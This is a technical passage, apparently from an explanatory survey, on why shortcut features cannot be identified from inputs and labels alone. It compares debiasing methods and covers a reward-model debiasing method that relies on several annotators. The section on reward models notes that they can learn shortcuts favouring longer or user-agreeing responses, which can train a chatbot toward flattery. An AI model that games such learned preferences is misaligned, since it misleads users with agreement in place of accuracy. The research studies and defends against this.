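| Shape indicates the other label | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape is therefore right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes could have produced this table:

- The shape determines the label, with 25% random errors, and the colour then follows the label. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
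- The colour determines the label, with 15% random errors, and the shape then follows the label. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Colour is the shortcut under the first process and shape is the shortcut under the second, but both processes produce the same combined data. A method that receives only the inputs and labels must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them.

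Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each process and tested the methods on new data in which the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time. The best possible accuracy is about 75% when shape is the intended feature and 85% when colour is.

| Training | Shape is intended | Colour is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL, which infers groups from a first model | 67.2 | 17.8 |
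| Invariant risk minimisation, told which half each example came from | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL relied on shape in both cases, yet it looks like a successful debiasing method in the first column and a very poor one in the second. Invariant risk minimisation succeeded both times because it selects a feature whose relation to the label stays the same across the two halves. This required extra information about where each example came from.

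Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of inputs and labels of the kind they study, another process with different intended features could have produced the same distribution. A method that works without further information must therefore assume something about which features are shortcuts. They cite Learning from Failure and Sanh and colleagues' small proxy model as examples. Both assume that the shortcut is the feature that a weak or biased model learns.

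Extra information can make the problem solvable. Lin and colleagues use an additional variable, such as when or where each example was collected, and prove when it is enough to identify the intended features. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues do not need separate information about the source, but their proof assumes that the data contain suitable attributes that are independent of the label.

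### Identifying intended features in reward models

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that it is possible to recover the features a reward model is meant to use even if nobody has identified the shortcut, which may seem to contradict this limit. A reward model predicts how much people will like a chatbot's response, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. It can learn shortcuts such as preferring responses that are longer or that agree with the user.

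The proof depends on having scores from several people and knowing who gave which score. Let $Z$ be the underlying features of a response. Person $k$ bases their score $R_k$ on a subset $A_k$ of these features:

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here, $W^{(k)}$ contains the weights that this person gives the features, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. If one person uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. The proof shows that a model can recover the shared features, possibly in a transformed form that preserves their information.

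To conclude that the shared features are the intended ones, Ng and colleagues need several further assumptions:

- Each person's score is a linear function of the features.
- The responses and the people's weights vary enough to tell the features apart, which requires at least as many independent sets of weights as there are features.
- Every person takes all the intended features into account.
- No shortcut influences every person.

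The result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' theorem because differences between people provide the extra information. But the guarantee can easily fail. If everyone in the group prefers longer responses, length is a shared feature, so the method would keep it as part of what people want. An ordinary dataset with a single label per example and no record of the annotator doesn't meet the guarantee's conditions.

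They tested only the easier case, in which a variable representing the shortcut is available, and not the version for unknown shortcuts. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred responses in the training data, then varied how often the phrase went with the better response at test time. The lowest accuracy across these variations was 63% for their method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. When the shortcut was an association between the topic of a shoe review and its sentiment, the lowest accuracies were 60%, 31% and 49%, respectively.
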